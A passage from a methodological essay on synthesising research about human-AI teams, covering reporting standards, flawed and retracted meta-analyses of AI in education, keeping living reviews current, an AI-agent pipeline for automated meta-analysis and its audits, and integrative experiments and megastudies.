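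RoB 2 has no questions about the AI's score when it works alone, which is essential for measuring synergy. In this trial, that score comes from only 30 responses. An assessor would also need to know who wrote the prompts, whether the AI received the same information as the clinicians, and whether its training data could have included the cases.

### What human-AI studies should report

Some of this information is easy to record during an experiment but impossible to recover years later. The following list covers more than CONSORT-AI does and uses an invented experiment on fake reviews as an example.

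- Model and version: the exact model, the dates of use, the settings and the full prompt. "ChatGPT" is not enough, because the model behind that name changes.
- AI accuracy on the cases shown: the AI was right on 22 of the 30 reviews in the experiment. Its 86% on the developer's test set is no substitute.
- Choice of cases: researchers drew the 30 reviews at random from 1,600. If they instead picked reviews that the AI often misjudged, they should say so and give the selection rule.
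- Timing of advice: participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's advice and could then revise. The paper should also say whether they could skip the advice or ask for more.
- Feedback: participants learned the correct answer after each of five practice reviews, but not during the main task.
- Incentives: everyone received $3, plus 10 cents for each correct answer.
- Participant-level data: the public file of decisions also lists the reviews that people left unanswered.

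CONSORT-AI already includes items on the algorithm's version and how researchers selected its input. Another item, on how the AI's output contributed to decisions, could cover the timing of advice, but authors could satisfy it without stating whether people answered before seeing the advice.

Experiments with a simulated AI need to report further details. In 2012, Laurel Riek published reporting guidelines for such "Wizard of Oz" studies in human-robot interaction. They include questions about how the person simulating the machine trained for the role and whether that person knew the hypothesis. These details matter for the 2024 synthesis because it includes simulated systems.

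Vaccaro and colleagues proposed a broader set of standards in their 2024 paper, which they call commensurability criteria. They want researchers to agree on:

- benchmark tasks for human-AI teams
- minimum levels of quality that the human, the AI and the team must reach
- incentive schemes, such as payments and bonuses
- a taxonomy of interaction protocols, interfaces and workflows
- performance measures, with scores for the human, the AI and the team.

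They also propose an open repository for raw data, code, system outputs and interaction logs.

A common taxonomy would help immediately, because coders now have to infer from each paper's description how people and AI worked together. Benchmark tasks are harder to justify. They would make experiments more comparable but narrow the range of tasks studied, and synergy is impossible on a benchmark that AI can solve perfectly. The five criteria omit the model's version, the choice of cases and outcome feedback, so they would not replace the list above.

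### Flawed syntheses of AI in education

Research on AI in education shows what can happen when analysts pool studies without checking them carefully. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) reports on an audit by Patrick O'Neill, who teaches at a community college in Indiana. All 39 meta-analyses of AI in education had found substantial benefits. O'Neill examined 14 of them, along with a sample of the studies they pooled. The 14 papers had appeared in journals from major publishers and had more than 3,000 citations.

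O'Neill found impossible statistics, references to papers that do not exist, and conclusions that went beyond the data. Analysts can catch some impossible statistics with simple arithmetic. For example, if 25 students each give a whole-number rating, the mean must be a multiple of 0.04, so a reported mean of 3.47 cannot be right.

The abstracts showed other problems. In one study, nursing students who spent three hours a week with an instructor using AI did better than students who had no study sessions. In another, students who chatted with a bot reported less anxiety, which is not a measure of learning.

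The nursing study could have had a low risk of bias on every RoB 2 domain if the researchers had assigned students at random, kept them all and marked the tests blind. Its result would then be a fair estimate of the effect of three extra hours with an instructor and an AI. But to estimate the effect of the AI alone, a reviewer needs a control group with the same instructor and hours. Reviewers therefore need eligibility criteria that specify a suitable comparison, as well as a risk-of-bias tool.

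In the preprint of the audit, quoted by the National Education Policy Center, O'Neill concludes that none of the 14 meta-analyses provided a valid basis for its claims. One reason is that none "had a coherent construct", meaning each pooled outcomes or uses of AI too different to represent one thing. The audit supports a strong conclusion about these 14 papers, but it doesn't show that the other 25 have the same flaws, although Justin Reich of MIT, who hosted a webinar on the audit, called all of them flawed.

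In a new meta-analysis that O'Neill is conducting, preliminary results from 44 well-designed experiments average about zero but range from very helpful to very harmful, according to The Hechinger Report's *An audit finds serious flaws in research on AI in education* (2026). This average is well below the 39 positive averages, but readers can't yet check which experiments O'Neill counted as well designed.

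In *Color Me Confounded*, Lawson, Martella and colleagues (2026) recoded the studies in two meta-analyses of ChatGPT and learning, one by Deng and colleagues and the other by Wang and Fan. For each comparison, they checked whether students with and without ChatGPT had similar teaching methods, practice for the final test and learning time. If ChatGPT gave students feedback, for instance, the control group also had to receive some kind of feedback. Many studies appear in both meta-analyses, so the columns below overlap.

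| | Deng and colleagues | Wang and Fan |
|---|---|---|
| Reported effect (g) | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Comparisons checked | 63 | 46 |
| Teaching methods matched | 11 | 4 |
| Teaching methods did not match | 19 | 17 |
| Too little information about teaching methods | 33 | 25 |
| Students could use ChatGPT in the final test | 7 | 8 |
| Clearly matched on methods, practice and time | 6 | 3 |
| No clear mismatch on any of the three | 43 | 29 |

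Where teaching methods differed, the difference almost always favoured the ChatGPT group. The comparisons that let students use ChatGPT in the final test measured human augmentation rather than learning. Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* reports that students' gains can weaken or disappear when they have to work without AI.

The last two rows of the table show how poor reporting limits any judgement about bias. In the meta-analysis by Deng and colleagues, 6 comparisons were clearly fair, 20 were clearly unfair, and the other 37 were reported in too little detail to judge. Lawson and colleagues could confirm the fairness of only one of the 27 comparisons in which ChatGPT users learned significantly more, and of none of the nine comparisons without a significant difference. Their results therefore undermine the claim that ChatGPT improves learning, but they don't show that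 it has no effect.

These judgements also depend on who makes them. In an early round of Lawson and colleagues' coding, pairs of coders agreed only 60% of the time. The team then dropped two categories and clarified the others, which raised agreement to over 80%.

### A retraction

Wang and Fan's meta-analysis appeared in May 2025 in Humanities & Social Sciences Communications, a Nature Portfolio journal. It pooled 51 studies, reported that ChatGPT had a large effect on learning performance (g = 0.867) and recommended its wide use in schools and universities. Other researchers cited it more than 500 times.

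In *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025)*, Ingebrigtsen and Lukic of the Arctic University of Norway asked for Wang and Fan's meta-analysis to be retracted. They had found many errors in the extracted data, and two weeks of correspondence with Wang and Fan had not resolved them. Plagiarism Today's *Study Claiming AI Helps Students Learn Retracted* (2026) describes the pair's main objections. The meta-analysis's forest plot, a chart of the individual effects, implied an average closer to 0.5 than to the reported 0.867. Wang and Fan had also mislabelled several studies and included one that had previously been retracted. Lawson and colleagues found further problems, including a duplicate study, a paper with no control group and another meta-analysis counted as an experiment.

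Data extraction errors can greatly distort results. A common one is entering a standard error as a standard deviation. With 25 people in each group, the standard deviation is five times the standard error, so this mistake turns a standardized effect of 0.4 into 2.0.

The journal retracted the paper on 22 April 2026, according to Government Technology. Its retraction notice cites "discrepancies in the meta-analysis" that undermine the editor's confidence in the analysis and conclusions, but readers cannot tell from the notice alone which numbers were wrong. Wang and Fan did not respond to the publisher, according to Plagiarism Today, so readers also have no public defence from them to weigh against the criticism.

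A well-conducted synthesis can also fail to answer the question. In *Why This AI Meta-Analysis Tells Us Less Than It Seems*, Pedro (2026) considers a newer meta-analysis by Gençdal and Çoğaltay methodologically solid. It had clear inclusion criteria and the usual checks, and found an effect of 0.80 on achievement. But many of its primary studies were small and short and used tests written by the researchers themselves. It also pooled tutoring systems, adaptive learning platforms and generative AI. A review like this could do well on AMSTAR 2, but its evidence would still rate as low certainty under GRADE because of the studies it pooled.

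These problems also occur outside AI research. *Exploring the Methodological Quality of Education Intervention Meta-Analyses* (Pellegrini, Pigott and colleagues, 2025) examined 247 meta-analyses of school programmes and found that few had registered a plan or shared data. It also describes an earlier assessment that found a low risk of bias in only 10 of 88 education reviews. Peer review is therefore a weak guarantee of quality, and researchers synthesising studies of human-AI teams should not rely on it alone.

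### What to do with weak studies

Analysts can exclude weak studies at the start, or include them and appraise them afterwards. Susanna Loeb's team at Stanford took the first approach. It had collected almost 900 studies of AI in education but considered only 20 good enough for its evidence summary, according to The Hechinger Report. This left a narrow evidence base, and none of the student-facing studies in the March 2026 edition took place in US schools. The updated review by Walker, Fesler and colleagues includes five that did. Loeb still thinks it is too early for a meta-analysis that would help schools.

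Another option is to give weak studies less weight. Suppose, using invented figures, that four sound studies have an average effect of 0.10, six flawed ones average 0.80, and all ten are equally precise.

| Treatment of the flawed studies | Calculation | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Include at full weight | (4 × 0.10 + 6 × 0.80) / 10 | 0.52 |
| Include at half weight | (4 × 0.10 + 3 × 0.80) / 7 | 0.40 |
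| Exclude | 0.40 / 4 | 0.10 |

If the flaws explain the whole difference, the true average is 0.10, and halving the weights still gives an estimate four times too high. Lower weights reduce the bias but don't remove it, and there is no principled reason to choose a half over a quarter. Weights based on a total quality score also treat all flaws as interchangeable, so a study could score eight out of nine and still have a useless control group.

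But the flawed studies might also have tested better AI systems, in which case excluding them would discard evidence of a real benefit. Exclusion also makes the average less certain. If each study has a standard error of 0.2 and the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.3, the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.22 on either side of the average with ten studies and 0.35 with four.

Analysts should set out in the registered plan how they will handle flawed studies, and the best approach depends on the flaw. They should exclude studies that cannot answer the question, such as those with the wrong outcome, no suitable control group or impossible numbers that the authors cannot explain. If a flaw may have distorted the results, as moderate dropout can, they should run a sensitivity analysis, which repeats the calculation without those studies. If enough studies have a low risk of bias,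 their average should be the main result, with the average of all eligible studies reported beside it.

When a study is poorly reported, analysts should ask its authors for the missing details. They can then calculate one average that counts the studies that are still unclear as sound and another that leaves them out. Lawson and colleagues did something similar when they counted fair comparisons twice, once with unclear cases counted as fair and once without them.

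In sensitivity analyses for their 2024 synthesis, Vaccaro and colleagues removed outliers and unusually influential results. Average synergy changed from −0.23 to −0.25 and average augmentation from 0.64 to 0.60, so a few extreme effects do not account for the averages. These analyses do not test the effect of poor study quality, because a badly flawed experiment can produce an unremarkable result. To test that, someone would have to assess the risk of bias in all 106 experiments and add the judgements to the public dataset.

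## Keeping a synthesis current as AI changes

Even a flawless experiment measures only the AI system its participants used, and that system may be gone by the time anyone reads a synthesis. Vaccaro and colleagues searched in July 2023 for papers published up to June 2023, and published their synthesis in October 2024. People still quote its averages. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, a June 2026 medical article on the language people use about AI, cites both averages, −0.23 and 0.64.

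The evidence is older than these dates suggest. Papers from 2020 and 2021 supplied 175 of the 370 effects, so the median effect was published in early 2022. It had been in print for more than two and a half years when the synthesis appeared, and for almost five by December 2026.

Most medical reviews seem to age more slowly. According to *PROTOCOL: Assessment of publication time in Campbell systematic reviews*, Shojania and colleagues (2007) found that 7% of reviews showed signs of being outdated at publication, and 11% within two years of the end of their search. In fields that publish a lot, *Systematic online living evidence summaries* gives a median survival of just under three years. The search behind the 2024 synthesis is already older than that.

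The comparison with medicine also leaves out that developers replace AI systems, whereas a drug stays the same. A review of AI assistance can therefore go out of date even without the new trials that would make a drug review outdated.

### Delays inside the primary studies

The AI in an experiment is often old by the time an analyst finds the paper. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, measured the time from the release of the newest model family named in a paper to the paper's publication for 5,775 medical papers. The mean rose from about four months in early 2023 to eighteen months in spring 2026.

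Part of this rise is automatic, since a model family with no new releases gets three months older every quarter. If researchers had kept using the 2023 mix of models, the mean delay would have reached about 33 months. They moved to newer models, but at little more than half the speed needed to keep the delay constant.

The median randomised trial tested a model released 21 months earlier, compared with three months for the median preprint. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found evidence that this gap had more to do with the choice of model than with slow trials. In 62% of trials, the model belonged to a discontinued family. Among papers on models still under development, trials were no further behind than other studies, although there were only 22 such trials. Researchers could therefore shorten the delay by choosing newer models. Half of the trials that named a model also did not specify its version.

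Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, examined 40 papers from many fields. The median age of the newest model in each paper was 395 days for journal articles and 56 days for preprints. Iacono chose the papers for variety, so these figures do not describe research as a whole. But both audits suggest that analysts who exclude preprints, as Vaccaro and colleagues did in both syntheses, end up with studies of noticeably older AI.

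Researchers also tend to test weaker models than the best available. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) compared the tested models with the best ones available at the time of testing, so the gap excludes publication delay. It measured the gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks and sets GPT-5 at 150. The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind, somewhat more than the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and the gap grew by about 4 points a year. The size of the gap is uncertain because most papers do not say when the tests took place. In the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points.

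### What ages quickly and what may last

Iacono argues that researchers should update individual claims instead of whole papers, because some claims become outdated faster than others. An AI's accuracy can change with the next release, while how people learn from an AI or come to trust it may change more slowly. Iacono has not tested this proposal, but a calculation shows why the distinction matters for human-AI teams.

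Suppose people are right 70% of the time on a task with two possible answers, and their errors are independent of the AI's. Suppose also that they respond to advice like the people in the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, with a RAIR of 0.34 and an RSR of 0.80, and that none of this changes as the AI improves.

| AI alone | Team | Compared with the human (points) | Compared with the better partner (points) |
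|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 71.7% | +1.7 | +1.7 |
| 77% | 74.6% | +4.6 | −2.4 |
| 90% | 77.8% | +7.8 | −12.2 |

People behave identically in all three rows, but augmentation more than quadruples and a small synergy becomes a large loss. So an average of either outcome describes a particular generation of AI. RAIR and RSR could stay useful for longer, because an analyst can combine them with the accuracy of a new system.

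How often people follow AI advice may change over time. In the ChatBench data that Kong and colleagues analysed, online workers followed GPT-4o in 70% of disagreements, while people in the ten older datasets accepted even correct advice only about a third of the time. The tasks differ, so this does not prove that behaviour has changed, but people may well be more willing to follow a chatbot that gives reasons than a bare label.

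### Why publication year is a poor measure of capability

In Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 synthesis, average synergy rose from −0.56 among papers from 2020 to 0.11 among those from 2023. They see this as a potential sign of progress, perhaps because researchers paid more attention to designing studies that produce synergy. They add that any progress was slow compared with the development of AI itself.

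Their other averages suggest a different explanation. Subtracting the team's advantage over the AI from its advantage over the human gives an estimate of how much the AI outperformed the human. The estimate is rough because the averages use different standard deviations and weights.

| Year | Team compared with human: g | Team compared with AI: g | AI's implied lead over humans |
|---|---|---|---|
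| 2020 | 0.64 | −0.21 | 0.85 |
| 2021 | 0.60 | −0.11 | 0.71 |
| 2022 | 0.58 | 0.82 | −0.24 |
| 2023, to June | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.14 |

AI systems improved over these years, but their lead over people in the experiments largely disappeared. Researchers may have moved to tasks that were harder for AI or recruited more skilled people. Synergy is easier to achieve when people and AI are closely matched, so the smaller gap could have raised average synergy even if nobody had learned to work better with AI.

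Publication year is also an imprecise guide to which AI people used. The middle half of the randomised trials in the audit by Bin Tareaf and colleagues tested models between six months and two and a half years old, so two trials published on the same day could easily involve models released two years apart. For the simulated systems in the 2024 synthesis, publication year is no guide to capability because researchers set the accuracy themselves. Analysts should code the model's release date and, above all, its accuracy on the cases in the experiment.

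### How AutoAnalysis works

A living review is a synthesis that its authors update as new studies appear. Updating by hand takes a lot of work, so researchers have tried to automate it. Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2026), in *Transforming evidence synthesis*, reviewed 61 studies of automated meta-analysis published up to 2024 and found only one that explored automating the whole process. In AutoAnalysis, Vaccaro and colleagues use AI agents for almost every stage:

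1. Search: an agent follows citations to and from the included papers. Together with the starting set, this had produced 15,495 records by 26 October 2026.
2. Cleaning: GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, checks that each paper is peer-reviewed and verifies details such as its title, date and abstract.
3. Screening: the same model reads the title and abstract. It kept 2,403 papers, or 16%.
4. Full-text review: GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, looks for a readable copy and applies the full eligibility criteria. It records its decision, its reason and whether it read the body of the article. It included 420 papers.
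5. Extraction: Astra records the means, standard deviations and numbers of participants for each combination of experiment, condition and outcome, which gave 1,955 effect sizes. It also codes moderators such as task type.
6. Synthesis: the pipeline fits the three-level model and updates the public website.

A single table stores the history of every paper, including the reasons for the agents' decisions. If someone finds a missing study, Vaccaro and colleagues can see at which stage the agents lost it.

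### How far the audits go

Vaccaro and colleagues did what they call a sanity check on 30 papers at each of three stages (screening, full-text review and extraction), but they report no error rate. They also had Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model, recheck a random sample of 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the full-text decisions, and it found no incorrect mean, standard deviation or sample size.

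These results are encouraging, but the samples are small. The 95% confidence interval is about 74% to 97% for agreement on 27 of 30 papers, and 66% to 93% for agreement on 25 of 30. Finding no errors in 30 papers is compatible with errors in up to about 10% of papers, or roughly 40 of the 420. The full-text disagreements arose when the auditing agent could not open the paper, so they reflect problems with access more than differences in judgement.

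The audit is weakest at detecting papers that the agents wrongly rejected. The screening agent rejected 13,092 records. If just 1% of these were eligible, AutoAnalysis would be missing 131 papers, almost a third of the number it includes. At that rate, a random sample of 30 records would contain about 25 rejected ones, with a 78% chance that all 25 were correctly rejected. An audit of 300 rejected records would have a 95% chance of including at least one eligible paper.

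Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that two agents can agree and both be wrong, since models from different families can make the same errors. They also note that early errors affect every later stage.

### Language models as coders

Jansen, Liebenow et al. (2025), in *Data extraction by generative artificial intelligence*, tested how well language models extract data that human reviewers had already coded. Extraction by hand can take up to three hours per paper, according to IPN, the German research institute where the two lead researchers work. Macnamara, in *Artificial Intelligence as a Partner in Meta-Analysis* (2026), reports that eight models together took less than an hour to do work that would take a person more than 6,500 hours. The models' accuracy ranged from high to low across variables and was consistently below that of the human coders, assuming the human codes were correct.

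Those accuracy figures are the kind of result that ages quickly, and AutoAnalysis uses newer models. The difference in accuracy between variables may last longer, because a sample size is usually printed in the paper, while the quality of a control group is a matter of judgement. Macnamara describes a test in which ChatGPT's accuracy at assessing risk of bias ranged from 57% to 97%, depending on the type of bias. In more than half of the errors in that test, a model had found the right evidence but misjudged it. In another test, three models were least accurate (67% to 70%) at judging whether the groups had received similar additional treatment. Reviewers of AI in education made the same kind of mistake when they pooled studies whose control groups had less teaching.

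Macnamara also warns that a researcher who sees an AI agent's answer first may defer to it, and that one who keeps adjusting the prompt until the agent agrees no longer has an independent second coder. An agent that reads only the main article may miss information in a supplement or data repository. During development, Vaccaro and colleagues extracted effect sizes themselves before comparing their records with the agent's, which is a sensible safeguard against deferring to it. Future audits should do the same for moderators and report agreement for each code separately.

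### Why the averages barely moved

The averages in AutoAnalysis are close to those from 2024, although most of the earlier systems were not generative. Better AI may still make a difference to teams. If people responded to advice as before, better AI should have raised augmentation and lowered synergy, but both estimates fell slightly.

The two collections differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the AI. AutoAnalysis excludes simulated systems, does not require a score for the AI alone, and draws on reviews of education, programming and creative work. A change in the mix of studies can hide a change in the effect of AI. In the 2024 synthesis, augmentation was 0.65 for decision tasks and 0.52 for the few creation tasks. Suppose augmentation for decision tasks had since risen to 0.76, but half of the newer effects came from creation tasks averaging 0.30. The overall average would be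 0.53, the same as in AutoAnalysis, despite the improvement in decision tasks.

The stable averages suggest that the 2024 pattern was not limited to older systems, but generative AI could still be a better partner than those systems. Vaccaro and colleagues could make the comparison fairer by calculating augmentation in only the 54 new experiments that measured the AI's performance alone, and comparing similar tasks across the two collections. A randomised experiment that gives people older and newer systems for the same task would be better still.

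### An example from medicine

AutoAnalysis took some of its starting papers from a meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues (2026) of clinicians working with language models. Anyone synthesising this research has to decide how to treat trials of older models, such as Goh and colleagues' trial of GPT-4, which found a gain of only 2 points. Two articles from September 2026, *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* and *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, still use that trial as evidence on whether AI helps physicians.

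A newer trial, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), had a more favourable result. Physicians listed a correct diagnosis among their top three in 65% of consultations without AI and 75% with it. The adjusted difference was 12.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 22.6).

The larger gain might be due to newer AI or to the way physicians used it. In the newer trial, the AI assisted during a simulated consultation, while in the older one, physicians could consult a chatbot about written cases. The scores also measure different things. A synthesis should therefore show the model and test date beside each result, and present the 2-point gain as a finding about GPT-4. The older trial also found that physicians with GPT-4 scored well below GPT-4 alone. That may still be true of current systems, but it needs to be tested.

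### When to update and when to retire a synthesis

Frequent updates are not always worth the effort. *Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence* followed 682 reviews that Cochrane published in 2010. By June 2017, 43% had an update. Of the 204 updates with a meta-analysis of the main outcome, 111 added no new trials to it and only 8 changed their conclusion. *Time to Update and Quantitative Changes in the Results* suggests that a fixed two-year schedule may not suit every review. *A surveillance system to assess the need for updating systematic reviews* describes an alternative in which analysts search for new evidence and decide how urgently each review needs an update.

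An average can be out of date even after new studies are added. Suppose a living review has 400 experiments with an average effect of 0.5, then adds 40 experiments on the much better AI that people now use, with an average effect of 0.9. With equal weights, the updated average is only (400 × 0.5 + 40 × 0.9) / 440 = 0.54, although the effect of the current AI is nearly twice the old average.

The following rules would deal with most of these problems:

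- Give the search date and the range of model release dates in the abstract, and report results in the past tense. "Teams scored lower in experiments published by June 2023" stays true, while "human-AI teams score lower" may not.
- Cite a living review by the date of its data release. Its website will change, and a p-value close to 0.05 can cross the threshold from one update to the next.
- Search for new studies on a schedule, but rewrite the conclusions when something important changes, such as the arrival of experiments on a new kind of AI.
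- Report recent systems separately as well as in the overall average. If there are too few experiments to pool, list them.
- Run a current model on the cases from older experiments, provided that the answers are not in its training data. This requires no participants and shows whether the AI's accuracy has changed enough to make the old effect sizes misleading.
- Retire claims one at a time. Analysts should stop using an effect size as a forecast once the systems behind it are out of use or much less accurate than their successors. They can keep a finding about how people respond to advice until newer experiments contradict it.
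- If nobody will maintain a synthesis, say so on its website and link to a newer one. Leave the old data available, since later analysts will need them to find out what has changed.

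## Designing experiments whose results can be combined

Updating a synthesis adds studies but doesn't make them easier to compare. In *Beyond playing 20 questions with nature*, Almaatouq, Griffiths and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers have to plan for comparison before they collect data. Almaatouq also co-wrote both syntheses of human-AI teams.

In 1973, the psychologist Allen Newell complained that nobody put the results of psychology's many experiments together. Researchers typically vary the one or two features their theory is about and hold everything else constant. Another team then studies the same effect with a different task, pay and participants. If the two results differ, either theory could be wrong, or one of the other differences between the studies could explain the gap. Larger samples and replications make each result more reliable, but they don't show which explanation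 is right.

Pooling the results later can't show how features work in combination. Suppose one laboratory finds that explanations lower a team's accuracy by 1 point when people get no feedback, and another finds that feedback raises it by 2 points when people get no explanations. If the effects add up, people who get both will do 1 point better than people who get neither. But they might do 6 points better if feedback teaches them which explanations to trust. Neither laboratory tested the combination, so a meta-analyst can't tell which is true. A third laboratory could test it, but if it used a different task and a different AI, its result would mix the effect of the combination with the effects of those changes.

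### From a map of experiments to a tested prediction

The alternative that Almaatouq and colleagues propose is the integrative experiment, which works as follows:

1. Researchers list the features that might matter and the values each can take. Every possible experiment then has a position in this "design space".
2. They run experiments at a sample of positions, chosen at random or spread evenly.
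3. They fit a model that predicts the result from the features.
4. They use the model to predict the results of combinations that nobody has tested.
5. They test some of those combinations and compare the results with the predictions.
6. They revise the features and the model, choose new combinations and repeat. If two experiments with identical features give different results, an important feature is missing from the list. If a feature never makes a difference, they can drop it.

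The model can be the same kind of regression that meta-analysts use to test moderators. But here the researchers assign the features themselves, so explanations aren't accidentally correlated with easy tasks or expert participants.

In an early example, Baribault and colleagues tested a claim that cues people can't consciously see still affect how they trade speed for accuracy. They randomised 16 features of the original experiment and ran nearly 5,000 small versions of it. According to Almaatouq and colleagues, the cues had an effect only in versions where people could consciously see them.

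### A worked example with eight features

Suppose researchers want to know how accurately people judge reviews with the help of an AI, and choose eight features with two values each.

| Feature | First value | Second value |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome feedback | None | After every case |
| Explanation | None | Highlighted words |
| Timing of advice | Before the person answers | After the person answers |
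| AI accuracy | 65% | 85% |
| AI confidence | Hidden | Shown |
| Pay | Fixed | Bonus for correct answers |
| Time limit | None | 20 seconds |
| Practice cases | None | Ten |

These features make 2⁸ = 256 combinations. Testing each on 100 people takes 25,600 participants. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the average for each combination has a standard error of 10/√100 = 1 point.

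The researchers could instead test a balanced sample of 64 combinations on 40 people each, or 2,560 people in all. Half get feedback and half do not, so the estimated effect of feedback has a standard error of 10 × √(2/1,280) = 0.40 points. The researchers can use the same 2,560 people to estimate the effects of explanations, timing and every other feature.

The model estimates 37 numbers, made up of one average, eight effects of single features and 28 effects of pairs. With a suitably balanced sample of 2,560 people, its prediction for any of the 256 combinations has a standard error of √(37 × 10²/2,560) = 1.2 points. Testing every combination directly on 100 people each would reduce the standard error only to 1 point and would take ten times as many participants.

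Testing only 64 of the 256 combinations relies on the assumption that features matter only singly or in pairs. Suppose feedback and explanations together add 4 points when the advice comes after the person's own answer and subtract 4 points when it comes before, but neither has any effect without the other. Even with data from all 256 combinations, a model limited to pairs would predict a gain or loss of 3 points instead of 4, and would be off by 1 point everywhere else. With only 64 combinations, analysts could also mistake the joint effect of feedback, explanations and timing for the effect of an unrelated pair of features.

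An experiment with only two values per feature also can't detect a curved relationship. Synergy tends to peak when the human and the AI are about equally accurate, so it could be higher with an AI that is 75% accurate than with either AI in the table.

The researchers should therefore test the predictions. They could run 16 of the 192 combinations they left out on 100 new people each. If the model is right, sampling error alone will make predictions and results differ by about √(1.2² + 1²) = 1.6 points. A much larger typical difference means that the model lacks a feature or an interaction. With this test, the study needs 4,160 people in total.

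To measure human augmentation, the researchers also need people who work alone. Only four factors can affect these people: feedback, pay, the time limit and practice. These make 16 combinations, which require another 640 participants at 40 people each. Measuring the AI's score on its own requires no participants.

With more features, researchers have to sample from the combinations. Twenty features with two values each make over a million, and 30 make over a billion. For spaces this large, Almaatouq and colleagues suggest active learning, in which an algorithm repeatedly chooses the next experiments according to how much their results would improve the model.

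### Megastudies

Researchers can also make results comparable by testing many treatments at once on the same outcome in the same population, without mapping the treatments' features. Milkman, Gromet and colleagues (2021) named this design the "megastudy" in *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science*. Their study covered 61,293 members of an American fitness chain. Thirty scientists, working in small independent teams, designed 54 four-week digital programmes to get the members to exercise more.

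About 45% of the programmes significantly increased weekly gym visits, by 9% to 27%. The best offered small rewards for returning after a missed workout. Only 8% had a significant effect after the four weeks ended. Collins's *Megastudy scepticism* puts the gains at 0.14 to 0.40 extra visits a week, on top of an average of 1.48.

A megastudy is a good way to choose among existing treatments. *A Crowdsourced Megastudy of 12 Digital Single-Session Interventions for Depression* (2025) describes another megastudy, which tested 25 short online treatments for partisan hostility and anti-democratic attitudes on 32,059 Americans. A hospital group could test 20 designs for showing AI advice on X-rays in the same way, using the same images, AI and pool of doctors for every design.

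The top result in a megastudy is probably too high, for the same reason as the better of two partners' scores. If 53 programmes all had the same true effect and the same number of participants, the highest-scoring one would be about 2.3 standard errors above the average by luck. The hospital group should test the winning design again before buying it.

The megastudy would also not show why that design won. If the winning design showed the AI's confidence, appeared after the doctor had given an answer and used larger type, any of the three features could be responsible. An integrative experiment would vary them separately, and researchers could then predict how an untested design would perform. Almaatouq and colleagues see the two methods as complementary, because researchers can describe a megastudy's treatments by their features and analyse them that way.

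### Integrative experiments on groups

The most complete integrative experiment so far concerns cooperation, not AI. In a public goods game, players decide how many coins to put into a shared fund, which grows and is then divided equally. The group earns most if everyone contributes, but each player earns more by holding back. In some versions, players can punish others by paying to take away their coins. Researchers had argued for over two decades about whether such punishment helps groups.

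Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, varied 14 features of the game, such as group size, number of rounds and whether players could chat. They tested 360 conditions on 7,100 people. They ran each of the first 320 conditions once to build their model. The other 40 formed 20 new pairs of games, one with punishment and one without, which they ran 8 to 12 times each to test the model's predictions. The final version appeared in Science, according to MIT Sloan (2026).

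On average, punishment raised contributions but lowered the groups' earnings. Across the new games, its effect on a standardised measure of earnings ranged from a 44% loss to a 29% gain. Recruitment, interface and procedure were the same throughout, so Alsobay and colleagues could attribute the differences to the games.

The best model explained 53% of the variation in earnings across the new games with punishment, relative to always guessing the average from the first wave. The averaged forecasts of 53 academics explained 2%, and those of 500 laypeople explained 5%. No individual forecaster beat the model. But the model also used each group's earnings without punishment, which probably accounts for some of its accuracy. And with only 20 new games, the confidence interval for its advantage over the academics' average forecast just includes zero.

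Whether players could chat was the most important feature in the model. Shuffling the data on it raised the model's prediction error by 60%, compared with 18% for the next most important feature. Longer games made punishment more effective only when players could chat. Two experiments that varied the length of the game would therefore have disagreed about whether length helps if only one of them allowed chat.

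In *The Task Space*, Hu, Whiting and colleagues (2026) applied the method to the question of when groups of people outperform individuals, which is close to the question of human-AI synergy. *The Task Space* uses crowdworkers' ratings to map 102 tasks from published experiments, so that researchers can calculate how similar any two tasks are. For the experiment, 1,231 people did 20 of these tasks alone or in groups of three or six. The results varied greatly by task, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Do Teams Outperform Individuals*.

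Researchers studying human-AI teams could use the map to choose tasks that cover the whole range, whereas Vaccaro and colleagues could only divide tasks into decisions and creation. But Almaatouq and Watts co-wrote both this paper and the one on punishment, so people who didn't propose the method still need to test it.

### Large experiments on AI

Several recent experiments on AI vary many conditions at once, although they don't follow every step of the method. The largest, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), had 76,977 British adults discuss politics with a chatbot that tried to change their minds. Its three studies covered 19 language models, 707 political issues and eight persuasion strategies, and measured persuasion in points on an agreement scale.

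| Change | Gain in persuasion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of only to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Choosing each reply with a model trained to predict persuasion (open-source models) | 2.32 |
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | 1.59 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.43 |

These gains are comparable because they come from similar conversations with people in one country. Using 707 issues also keeps the averages from depending on one topic on which people are easily persuaded.

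*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* shows how efficient crossed conditions can be.

The main study in this 2025 paper had about 2,000 participants, who talked to a language model repeatedly. The researchers steered the model's behaviour at different strengths, with about 400 people at each. They also varied whether the conversations were emotional or political and whether the model remembered earlier ones. The group sizes imply five strengths and so 20 combinations (5 × 2 × 2), with about 100 people in each. But the researchers could use all 2,000 people to compare emotional with political conversations, and all 2,000 again to compare models with and without memory.

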